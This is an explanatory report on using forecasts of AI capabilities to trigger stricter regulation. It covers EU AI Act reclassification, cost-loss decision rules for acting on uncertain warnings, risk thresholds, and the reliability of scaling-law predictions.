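# Using Forecasts of AI Capabilities to Trigger Stricter Regulation

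## What it means to move an AI model or use into a stricter category

Some AI laws sort models or their uses into categories, with different duties for each. A company with a model in the strictest category may have to test it for dangerous abilities and protect it against theft, while a company with a model one category down may only have to publish documents about it. Reclassification means moving a model or a use into a different category, usually a stricter one. Regulators need a way to do this because models keep gaining abilities and people keep finding new uses for them, so the lists that lawmakers write soon become outdated.

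Deciding when to move a model into a stricter category is difficult. A developer can estimate how much computation a training run will take before it begins, but finds out what the model can do only by testing it afterwards, and users often discover more after release. Changing a rule can take many months, and companies need further time to comply. A regulator who waits for proof that a model is dangerous may therefore get the new duties in place only after someone has been harmed. Acting on a forecast lets the regulator start sooner, but will sometimes put costly duties on a model that never becomes dangerous. Whether acting early is worthwhile depends largely on how reliable the forecasts are.

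### Models and uses in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive body, explicit powers to reclassify both models and uses, which it classifies separately. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable, the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

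General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Under the EU AI Act, their providers have duties on matters such as transparency and copyright. Some of these models also fall into a stricter tier, for models "with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", roughly those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that make up its training compute. *Article 55* requires the provider of a model in this tier to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attacks to find its weaknesses. The provider must also assess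 and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on.

The other classification depends on what a system is used for. Sorting job applications and scoring people for credit are high-risk uses, while spam filters and video games are not, even if they run the same model. The rules for high-risk systems apply from December 2027. According to the European Commission, a high-risk system will then need risk assessment, good data, activity logs, detailed documentation, clear information for the organisation using it, human oversight, and adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity before it can go on sale. The Act also bans a short list of practices outright.

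A model can therefore be in the stricter tier while most products built on it are subject to few requirements, and a small, unremarkable model can be part of a high-risk system. Moving a model into a stricter category is a separate decision from moving a use into one, and requires different evidence.

### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that starts a reclassification or a review when met. Most existing triggers are thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes thresholds as simple decision rules that compare a quantity with a set value and apply more scrutiny to whoever is above it. The quantity can be a proxy, a measured capability, a forecast or a count of harms.

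Training compute is the standard proxy for a model's capabilities. Lawmakers use thresholds such as $10^{25}$ operations because big training runs tend to produce capable models, and because developers know early how much compute a run will use.

A measured capability is closer to what worries people. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a benchmark on finding software vulnerabilities, where a high score would identify models that could help with cyberattacks. More generally, the AI Act allows the Commission to judge high-impact capabilities by "indicators and benchmarks".

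The most fully developed example of a forecast trigger is the economist Jason Abaluck's proposal in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026). A set of AI forecasting models would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each model would estimate the probability of specified disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the company carried on as planned. If a probability exceeded a set level, the regulator would intervene. Abaluck thinks the most natural response would be to pause development until the probability fell. He leaves the level to separate analysis, but says that a 10% chance of an extinction event within a year would require immediate action.

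Observed harm is the oldest kind of trigger. In 2026 EU lawmakers banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent because, according to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these "nudification" apps were already in widespread use. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that the Commission had acknowledged by March of that year that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. The new ban took effect in December. It required no forecast, but it did not protect the people whose images the apps had already altered.

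These triggers differ most in when the information arrives, which Bommasani and colleagues call "determination time". A developer can estimate compute before training, but gets test results only after development and learns about effects on the public only after deployment. Some duties make no sense if the trigger comes late. For example, a company cannot apply careful practices to its training data once it has finished training. But the earliest information is also the least useful for judging danger. Compute does not reflect how a developer distributes a model or who adopts it. Forecasting is an attempt to avoid this trade-off by estimating the late information early, and its value depends entirely on how accurate those estimates are.

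The AI Act already requires a limited kind of forecasting. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities "or it becomes known that it will be met". When the condition is the compute threshold, the forecast is easy because the provider is predicting the size of a training run it has planned itself. It is much harder to predict that the finished model will be able to help a novice make a weapon.

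### From signal to protection

A trigger protects the public only through a series of steps. First there has to be a signal, such as a test score or a forecast probability, and someone with authority has to decide that it is good enough. That decision has to take legal effect so that the duty binds the company. The company then has to comply, which may mean hiring security staff or building filters that do not exist yet. Even then, the public is protected only if the measures work.

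Each of these steps takes time, and the warning has to come early enough to cover all of them. The lead time is the interval between a warning and the arrival of the capability it warns of. If $L$ is the lead time, protection is in place when the capability arrives only if

$$L \ge t_{\text{decision}} + t_{\text{legal effect}} + t_{\text{compliance}}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that an accurate forecast gives a regulator nine months' warning of a dangerous capability. The regulator takes two months to decide, the rule takes six to come into force, and companies take four to comply. Protection then arrives three months after the capability. Harm may take longer to appear if people need time to adopt the capability before they can do damage with it, but it may begin immediately if the model is already public and someone is waiting to misuse it.

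Forecasts can also be wrong in two ways. They can predict a capability that does not arrive, which is a false alarm, or fail to predict one that does, which is a miss. Neither error can be identified unless the forecast names a date and an event, since "models will eventually be able to do this" can never turn out false. Abaluck asks that every forecast be as precise as a contract on a betting market, and gives an example: a particular model goes on general release before a stated date without enhanced biological safeguards, and within a year it contributes substantially to an incident that kills at least a million people.

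Even a precise forecast can be hard to score. If a regulator pauses development because of a warning and the capability never appears, the warning may have been a false alarm, or the pause may have worked. Abaluck's partial answer is to have the same forecasters also predict smaller, more frequent events, such as release dates and benchmark results, to build a record that others can check. That record would show whether they are good at predicting benchmark results, but it would be weaker evidence of whether they can predict disasters.

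Misses are complicated because a capability may be present for some time before anyone notices it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that testing can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. A model that fails a task may still be able to do it with a prompt or tools the testers didn't find. A regulator who relies on tests can therefore fail to detect a dangerous capability that a model already has.

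Compliance can also fail to protect people. When Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023, researchers had to apply for access to the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Within about a week, users had posted them on several websites. Stricter duties on a provider do little about copies that other people already hold, so reclassifying a model after its weights are public may achieve very little.

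### Where the idea came from

The LLaMA case appears in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper that set out much of the argument for acting early. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, a large group from universities, think tanks and AI companies, argued that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, both during development and after release. They wrote that a model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular abilities can improve quite suddenly. Abilities can also grow after release without a new training run. For instance, users had found that simply asking a language model to reason step by step made it much better at some problems.

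They therefore wanted the rules to cover "frontier AI", which they defined to include models that *could* have dangerous capabilities as well as those that do. Many of the precautions they wanted have to begin before anyone knows whether a model has such capabilities, so deciding whether it belongs in the category can require a forecast. They suggested using a very large amount of training compute as a first way to identify these models, but admitted that their definition was not yet precise enough for a law.

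Holden Karnofsky made the idea more specific in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment specifies in advance which safeguards must be in place if a model has a given capability. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays. Karnofsky credits the term to an earlier paper, and the first companies had published such policies in late 2023. The main example is a model that can guide a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model crosses the "tripwire" if it would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The developer could then release the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that help from it, and would have to store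 the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them.

Part of the attraction is political. People who expect such a model next year can sign the same commitment as people who think it will never arrive, because the second group expects to pay for little more than the tests.

Abaluck objects that commitments of this kind wait until a model has already achieved a capability, and by then a dangerous change may have happened in something nobody was measuring. This is only partly fair, because Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper allows for a "buffer", in which safeguards are required once tests suggest that the tripwire is near. The paper also quotes an early OpenAI policy that required tighter security if the company's models reached a high level of risk "or are forecasted to reach" it. Still, a buffer normally relies on tests of an existing model, whereas a forecast is about a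 model nobody has built, and the buffer fails if the next model goes straight from below it to past the tripwire. How much this difference matters depends on how often and how far capabilities jump.

### Forecasting an ability and forecasting a harm

Predicting whether a use of AI will hurt people involves more unknowns than predicting what a model can do. Anderljung and colleagues point out that whether what a model does is harmful may depend almost entirely on context its developer cannot see. The same skill at writing copy, for example, can serve a company newsletter or a propagandist. They also note that AI that finds software flaws could help defenders more than attackers, if defenders use it to patch the flaws first. Karnofsky makes a similar concession about weapons, for example, that tight enough controls on ordering synthetic DNA might stop an attacker who had expert advice from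 an AI model.

A forecast of harm is therefore a chain of forecasts. With invented numbers again, suppose there is an 80% chance that models gain some ability within two years, a 50% chance that people then adopt it for a risky purpose on a large scale, and a 30% chance that existing defences fail if they do. The chance of serious harm by this route is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 12%. Someone could predict the first number very well and still be badly wrong about the chance of harm. For many uses, the first number hardly matters. A system that sorts job applications can treat people unfairly without any advanced abilities, and trends in the power of the leading models would not have predicted this harm.

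The tests for models and uses overlap somewhat, because the Commission can also consider a model's reach, including its number of business users, when it decides whether the model poses systemic risk. But to add a use to the high-risk list, the Commission must weigh the factors in *Article 7*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu. These include how widely people use the system or are likely to use it, whether it has already caused harm, whether a human can override it, how easily someone can reverse the outcome, and what protection other laws already give. Testing the underlying model would reveal very little of this.

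The words "likely to" allow for forecasts, but in practice the Commission has relied on evidence of harm. Its first review of the banned and high-risk lists, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), drew on consultations and a database of 3,791 reported AI incidents, mostly from press coverage. The Commission asked for "demonstrable and comparable risk" before any addition to the high-risk list, and said that technological novelty or public concern would not be enough.

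Chatbots that offer emotional support or something like therapy without being medical devices were one of the hardest cases in the review. In its report, the Commission counts those that read users' emotions as high-risk already, and says that existing bans may cover the most harmful ones. It found no listed use that fitted most of the rest, and decided to watch them closely and collect more evidence in the coming years. In *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, Smith (2026) reports that products of this kind have caused documented deaths in Europe, but overstates the gap a little by saying that they still fall entirely outside the high-risk category.

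## How good a forecast must be before a regulator should act on it

No forecast of AI capabilities will be certain, so a regulator needs a way to decide when a danger is probable enough to justify acting early. Meteorologists have studied the same problem since the early twentieth century. People who grit roads or grow fruit also have to pay for precautions before they know whether they will need them. The rule for when they should pay also applies to regulation, with a few changes.

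### The cost-loss rule

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, sets out the standard model. Taking a precaution costs $C$, whether or not the bad weather comes. If it comes and nobody has taken the precaution, the loss is $L$. When the probability of bad weather is $p$, doing nothing costs $pL$ on average and acting costs $C$, so acting is cheaper whenever

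$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

In the studies Richardson cites, this ratio was about 0.125 for gritting roads in winter, 0.03 for drying raisins, and between 0.01 and 0.12 for deciding how much fuel to load onto an aircraft. A council with a ratio of 0.125 should send out its gritters when the chance of ice is more than one in eight, even though the roads will usually stay clear.

For an AI regulator, $C$ is the cost of imposing stricter duties early, including the value of products that arrive late or never. $L$ is the harm that the duties would prevent. If the harm would cost fifty times as much as the duties, $C/L$ is 2%, and the regulator should act on any probability of harm above that. Waiting until the harm is more likely than not would make sense only if the duties cost half as much as the harm.

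The basic model assumes that acting prevents the whole loss, which few rules would do. If the duties prevent only a fraction $e$ of it, the regulator should act when

$$p > \frac{C}{eL}$$

If $C/L$ is 2% and the duties prevent half the harm, the threshold rises to 4%. If the model's weights are already on the internet, $e$ may be so small that the right-hand side exceeds 1, so no forecast could justify the cost.

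Being able to undo the decision lowers the bar. Suppose the regulator can lift the duties once it is clear that the danger has not appeared, so that a false alarm costs only $C_r$ instead of the full $C$. Acting then costs $pC + (1-p)C_r$ on average, which is less than $pL$ when

$$p > \frac{C_r}{L - C + C_r}$$

With invented values of 100 for the harm, 2 for lasting duties and 0.5 for duties that the regulator soon lifts, the probability needed to justify acting falls from 2% to about 0.5%. In a real case, the drop depends on how much of their spending companies can recover. A company can resume a postponed release, but it can't get back what it spent on a security system it turned out not to need.

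### What a warning means

A regulator may receive an alarm instead of a probability, and then has to work out what the alarm implies. In an invented example, a dangerous capability arrives in 5% of periods. A warning system catches 80% of these arrivals, but also sounds in 10% of the periods when nothing arrives.

Over 1,000 periods there would be 50 arrivals, of which the system would catch 40 and miss 10. It would also give false warnings in 95 of the other 950 periods. Of its 135 warnings, 40 would be correct, so after a warning the chance that the capability is coming is about 30%. The system would give no warning in 865 periods, 10 of which would contain an arrival, so without a warning the chance is about 1.2%. With $C/L$ at 2%, the regulator should act on every warning, even though about 70% of them are false.

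If acting costs 2 and an arrival without protection costs 100, the totals over the 1,000 periods are as follows.

| Policy | Periods with action | Arrivals without protection | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Always act | 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Act on warnings | 135 | 10 | 1,270 |
| Act with perfect foresight | 50 | 0 | 100 |

The table shows that a regulator with no warning system should act in every period, because the capability arrives in 5% of periods, which is above the 2% bar. A warning system saves money by identifying periods in which it is safe not to act, so the regulator must be able to trust it when it gives no warning.

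Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives the general conditions. Let $s$ be the base rate (how often the event happens), $H$ the share of events that the system catches, $F$ the share of other periods in which it sounds, and $r$ the ratio $C/L$. Following the warnings is cheaper than never acting if $H/F > \phi$, and cheaper than always acting if $(1-H)/(1-F) < \phi$, where

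$$\phi = \frac{r}{1-r} \cdot \frac{1-s}{s}$$

In the example, $\phi$ is about 0.39. The system passes both tests because $H/F$ is 8, which is above $\phi$, and $(1-H)/(1-F)$ is 0.22, which is below it. If the system caught fewer than about 65% of arrivals, it would fail the second test, and the regulator would do better to ignore its forecasts and always act. This standard is hard to meet for AI because, as Barnett and Thiergart argued, a model can have abilities that its testers fail to find.

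A warning is much less reliable when the danger is rare. If the capability arrived in one period in 1,000 and the system were otherwise the same, the chance of it arriving after a warning would be only 0.8%, and the regulator should ignore the warning. Stephenson shows that as an event becomes vanishingly rare, a warning system can reduce average losses only if it gives warnings much less often than the event happens.

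A regulator may care more about avoiding the worst outcomes than about the average. Stephenson works through a case with a base rate of one in thirty and a cost-loss ratio of one in ten. Average losses were lowest when the warning system gave false alarms in 8% of the periods without an event. To minimise the loss that users would exceed only 1% of the time, it had to give false alarms in 23% of those periods. Someone who mainly wants protection against a disaster should therefore accept many more false alarms.

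### Setting the trigger early enough

Even a correct decision to act fails if the duties take effect too late. When the regulator can measure a capability as it grows, it can allow for this delay by setting the trigger below the dangerous level.

Suppose the ability doubles every $d$ months and a rule needs $T$ months, from the trigger to full compliance, before it bites. During that time the ability goes through $T/d$ doublings and grows by a factor of $2^{T/d}$. If $A^*$ is the dangerous level, the trigger must therefore be no higher than

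$$A_{\text{trigger}} = \frac{A^*}{2^{T/d}}$$

If the delay is $T = 18$ and the doubling time is $d = 6$, the ability doubles three times before the rule takes effect, so the trigger has to be set at one-eighth of the dangerous level. If a model becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take an expert 40 hours, the regulator has to start the process when models can do five-hour tasks. The delay and doubling time here are invented, but researchers have measured growth rates for some abilities, including the length of task that models can complete.

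The formula assumes steady growth, and its results depend heavily on the rate. If the ability doubled every four months instead of six, it would go from one-eighth of the dangerous level to the full level in a year, and the rule would come six months late. A sudden jump from below the trigger to above the dangerous level would leave the regulator no time to act.

Other delays and errors require a larger margin. If testers examine models only every six months, they may discover up to six months late that an ability has crossed the trigger, which raises the factor from 8 to 16. Tests that bring out only half of a model's true ability would double the factor again. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which describes how providers can meet their duties under the AI Act, requires a safety margin for such reasons. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi,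 Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), the margin has to allow for improvements after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and people getting around the safeguards. The paper also found that companies' own safety frameworks often omit this margin.

The earlier a forecast triggers stricter regulation, the more can happen before the predicted danger arrives, including a slowdown in AI progress that prevents it. Regulators who need a long lead time will therefore usually have to act on lower probabilities and accept more false alarms.

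### Whether the probabilities deserve trust

The cost-loss rule works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and so on. Richardson points out that users can correct for a forecaster's consistent errors. If events that someone rates at 10% happen 30% of the time, a regulator can read "10%" as 30%. But the regulator needs a long enough record of past forecasts to see the pattern.

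Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. In the earlier example, a forecaster who gave a 5% chance in every period would have perfect calibration and would never help anyone tell a dangerous period from a safe one. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, takes account of both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

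$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Brier scores are of little use for judging forecasts of rare catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% a year and another puts it at 0.5%. If the regulator's threshold for acting is 2%, it should act if the first forecaster is right and wait if the second is. After ten years without a catastrophe, the first forecaster has a Brier score of 0.0025 and the second has a score of 0.000025, which looks a hundred times better. But the chance of ten years without a catastrophe was 60% if the first forecaster was right and 95% if the second was, so the decade of evidence barely helps to decide between them. A regulator that chose forecasters by score would still pick the one who gave the lower risk. Only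 a record that included several catastrophes could settle the matter, and the forecasts are meant to help prevent those catastrophes.

A summary score can also make useful forecasts look poor. Richardson examined forecasts of heavy rain, which fell about 2% of the time. The forecasts scored only 0.06 on the Brier skill score, where 0 means no better than always stating the long-run frequency and 1 means perfect. Yet users whose cost-loss ratio was near 2% got about 60% of the benefit of perfect forecasts. The skill score averages the benefit over users with every possible ratio, and most of those users would never have acted on such a small chance of rain. A regulator guarding against very large harms has a low ratio, so it should judge forecasters by how well they distinguish a 1% chance from a 5% chance, since distinguishing 40% from 60% hardly affects its decisions.

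### From acceptable risk to a capability threshold

Other industries often set the acceptable probability of harm in advance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls such a limit a risk threshold and defines it by the likelihood and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats the annual risk of death to a member of the public from any one plant as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

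Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which stricter measures are due. First, someone decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then build a risk model of how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm. They use it to work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and which safeguards would bring it back down. Koessler and colleagues think AI companies setting capability thresholds had mostly asked whether an ability *could* lead to large-scale harm and paid too little attention to how likely that harm was.

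Suppose, to use invented numbers, that society will accept at most a 0.1% yearly chance that a novice uses AI to carry out a mass-casualty attack. If one novice makes a serious attempt each year, the safeguards have to apply once a model gives that person a 0.1% chance of success. If novices try only once a century, the safeguards can wait until the chance of success is 10%, the figure in Karnofsky's example of a tripwire. Two regulators who disagreed this much about how often novices try would set capability thresholds that differ by a factor of 100, and no test of the model could settle their disagreement.

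Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are the weak point of the proposal. There have been few incidents to learn from, so analysts must rely on models and expert judgment. They have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail, and some dangers may not have occurred to anyone. The relevant information is also divided, since companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence about who might want to misuse them. Koessler and colleagues therefore conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve. They suggest collecting data on near misses and small-scale harms, and asking separate assessors to judge each step of an attack so that no one person can easily sway the overall estimate.

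A company whose release depends on a low estimate has an incentive to steer the forecast towards one. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* and found very strong agreement that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (an average of 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2). Respondents disagreed more about deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. Those outside the private sector leaned in favour, at 0.70, while those in it were close to neutral, at −0.08. In an accompanying public consultation, one participant objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

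Companies currently decide most of this themselves. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's Code of Practice requires providers to define measurable, capability-based risk tiers in advance but lets them choose how much risk is acceptable. Fixing the tiers beforehand at least stops a company from relaxing its standards just before a release. Few of the resulting policies resemble those of aviation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one developer's policy that counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The policy doesn't give a probability at which that harm would become unacceptable, so nobody can check whether its capability thresholds are set correctly.

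### Costs, disputed losses and tired listeners

Critics of early action point out that duties imposed on a harmless model can delay new medicines and better software, and may lead small companies to give up. The rule already includes these losses in $C$, but they are hard to estimate. Ziosi and colleagues say that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high and many of the harms are difficult to measure.

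Regulators can reduce this problem by matching the measure to the probability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that extra testing costs 0.1% of the harm it would prevent, strong security costs 2%, and a pause in development costs 20%. A forecast that the harm is 5% likely would justify the tests and the security but not the pause. Koessler and colleagues suggest similar steps, such as requiring a company to notify the regulator or run more thorough evaluations when its estimated risk crosses a limit. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues strongly supported closer scrutiny before deployment in that situation, with an average of 1.49. Much of the case against acting on uncertain forecasts applies mainly to drastic measures.

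People also disagree about how large $L$ is. Koessler and colleagues cite a review in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Some regulators also weigh large accidents out of proportion to their expected death toll. For example, the Dutch nuclear regulator requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely.

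These disputes do not always affect the decision. Suppose the duties in the earlier example cost $1 billion. A warning means a 30% chance, so the regulator should act on it if the harm would exceed about $3.4 billion. Someone who puts the harm at $10 billion and someone who puts it at $1 trillion can agree on that. They would disagree when the system gives no warning, because the chance is then 1.2% and the harm would have to exceed about $87 billion to justify acting.

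Aid agencies face the same difficulty when they release money before a flood or drought. MacLeod, Kniveton and Todd note that analysts have applied the cost-loss model to this practice. *Bridging forecast verification and humanitarian decisions* recommends checking that a trigger works under every plausible combination of costs and losses. It also stresses the need to count the damage done by acting when no disaster follows.

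The check is less helpful when some people think the harm could include human extinction. If $L$ has no practical upper limit, $C/L$ approaches zero, and under the rule a regulator should act on almost any probability, including ones far too small to estimate. Here the advice to let risk estimates inform decisions without determining them seems right, because the rule's result would depend almost entirely on a number nobody can verify.

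Regulators can set thresholds before they have good numbers. *AI risk thresholds*, written by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) for the 2025 AI summit in Paris, argues for interim thresholds based on expert consensus and revised regularly. According to CFG, regulators of radiation and food safety have commonly done this where experimental data were scarce. An interim threshold still relies on a guess about risk, but critics can see the guess and argue for changing it.

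People may stop listening after too many false alarms. If a regulator acts on any forecast of 2% or higher, as many as 98% of warnings could be false even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) adds this effect to the cost-loss model by assuming that fewer people comply when the threshold for a warning is low. With a cost-loss ratio of 1% and listeners who were only mildly put off by false alarms, the best threshold rose to about 30%, and using it cut expected costs by more than half. That result depended on confident forecasts being fairly common. When they were rare and listeners were very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saved less than 5%, because people ignored nearly all warnings except near-certain ones, which were very rare.

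AI regulation is closer to the case with rare, uncertain warnings, so a much higher bar would probably recover little. Companies also can't ignore a binding duty the way a driver can ignore a weather warning. The fatigue is more likely to affect politicians, who could weaken the trigger after a few damaging mistakes. This is another reason to attach light measures to weak warnings and keep burdensome ones for strong warnings.

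It would be a mistake to ask forecasters to sound less alarmed. Roulston and Smith argue that forecasters should report their best estimate of the probability and leave the decision to whoever has to weigh the costs. If forecasters lower their estimates to avoid false alarms, they make that decision themselves without telling anyone, and a regulator applying the cost-loss rule will then act too late.

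## Predicting capabilities from scale and past trends

Language models get better at predicting text in a very regular way as developers use more computation to train them, and the best scores on broad tests of ability have risen fairly steadily from year to year. Researchers extrapolate from training compute to estimate what a planned model will be able to do, and from past scores to estimate when the leading models will reach a given level. A regulator could attach a trigger to either estimate. Both kinds of estimate are more accurate for averages over many tasks than for any single ability, which is a problem because most capability thresholds concern single abilities.

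### From training compute to a test score

Developers train a language model mostly by having it predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast body of text. Its loss measures how badly it does this on text outside its training data. The relation between loss $L$ and training compute $C$ is close to a power law:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-b}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate $a$ and $b$ by training a series of small models and fitting the curve to their losses. If $b$ is 0.05, ten times as much compute removes about 11% of the loss above $L_\infty$. A developer can use the fitted curve to estimate the loss of a far larger model before paying to train it.

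A low loss is neither useful nor dangerous in itself, so a second step has to turn the loss into a score on some task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give a typical formula for the cases where this works well:

$$y = k e^{cL} + d$$

where $y$ is the score and researchers again fit the constants $k$, $c$ and $d$ to small models.

OpenAI made predictions of this general kind for GPT-4. According to the company's technical report of 2023, it predicted the model's loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted the success rate on a set of short programming problems from runs that used at most one-thousandth. Both predictions came close, although OpenAI had set aside the 15 hardest problems. The company wrote that knowing a model's capabilities before training "can improve decisions around alignment, safety,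 and deployment", in a passage that Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) quote in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*

Both steps introduce errors. The curve relating compute to loss holds for one recipe of data, model design and training method, so a developer who changes the recipe between the small runs and the large one may get a different curve. The formula also covers only the initial training on text. Since late 2024, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems, and have let models reason at length before answering. A forecast based on loss omits any ability these methods add.

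In the step from loss to score, a small error can become a large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score on some task follows

$$y = \frac{1}{1+e^{20(L-2)}}$$

If a test score rises steeply as loss falls, a model with a loss of 2.05 might score 27% and one with a loss of 1.95 might score 73%. An error of about 5% in the predicted loss could then lead forecasters to mistake a model that usually fails for one that usually succeeds. Testing small models would not help much, because models with losses between 2.3 and 2.4 would all score below 0.3%, too close together for a test of ordinary size to distinguish. Researchers dispute how often abilities really jump like this and how often the scoring method produces the jump.

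### Why single tasks are hard to predict

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy or showed too little trend to extrapolate. Many of these tasks came from well-known benchmarks.

The forecast can also depend on which text researchers use to measure loss. When Lourie and colleagues measured it on web pages, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to get good at a conversational question-answering test sooner than models trained on the C4 dataset. When they measured it on computer code, the order reversed. Results also differed between laboratories. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different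 model design and number of answer choices.

The 61% failure rate is not a reliable estimate of how often a leading company's forecasts fail. Much of the evidence comes from small models (those in one of the two studies had at most a billion parameters), and a company can choose to report predictions only for tasks where its curve fits. In at least one case, a reading test seemed to show no trend because the models in one study were too similar in loss, and a trend appeared across a wider range. Lourie and colleagues think that better methods may eventually solve some of these problems. But a regulator has to ask about dangerous tasks whether or not they scale predictably, and it needs evidence that the curve works for each of them.

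Schaeffer and colleagues used five families of models and twelve benchmarks to explain part of why performance on multiple-choice tests is hard to predict. They measured the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, and on a benchmark of science questions, its correlation with training compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when they rescaled the probability to compare the correct answer only with the wrong answers on offer. It fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

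Test scores are harder to predict than loss because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. For example, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 6% and the most tempting wrong answer 4%, so it answers correctly. A larger model might give them 12% and 15%. The probability of the right answer has doubled, as the trend in loss would suggest, but the larger model gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, researchers would have to predict how the probability of each wrong answer changes with scale. Schaeffer and colleagues think this may be possible.

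Multiple-choice questions are a fairly simple case. A test of whether a model can guide a novice through making a weapon has many more steps between the model's word probabilities and the result, and each step can weaken the relationship between compute and the result. Averages across many tasks are easier to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier work that found clearer trends in combined results from dozens of benchmarks than in individual tasks.

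### Predicting from other models' scores

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, make use of this regularity. They avoid training new models and instead collect the benchmark results of about 100 public ones. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few general ability factors can summarise most of the differences between them. If $S_m$ stands for the factors of model $m$, $C_m$ for its training compute and $E_m$ for its success rate on some harder task, the method fits

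$$S_m = \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad \log\frac{E_m}{1-E_m} = \beta^\top S_m + \alpha$$

The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ differ between model families, since some developers get more ability from the same compute. All families share $\beta$ and $\alpha$, which link general ability to the harder task, so a researcher can estimate them from many developers' models at once.

Ruan and colleagues could use GPT-4's scores on simpler tests to predict how well it would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. They also found that several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly followed smooth S-shaped curves, which they could predict from weaker models. A regulator could use the method without access to any company's training runs. A proposed formula for scoring models under the EU AI Act builds on it.

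GPT-4 was already on the market, however, and an existing model's results are easier to predict than those of a model nobody has trained. The method also needs some models that have already had a little success at the harder task, since otherwise $\beta$ cannot be estimated. And it assumes that abilities will keep rising together. If a developer trained a model heavily on virology, its general factors might be of very little use in predicting its skill at virology.

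### METR's time horizon

A regulator who only wants to know when the leading models will reach a given level of capability can look at their results over time and ignore compute. The best-known measure for this is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of the tasks a model can do, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

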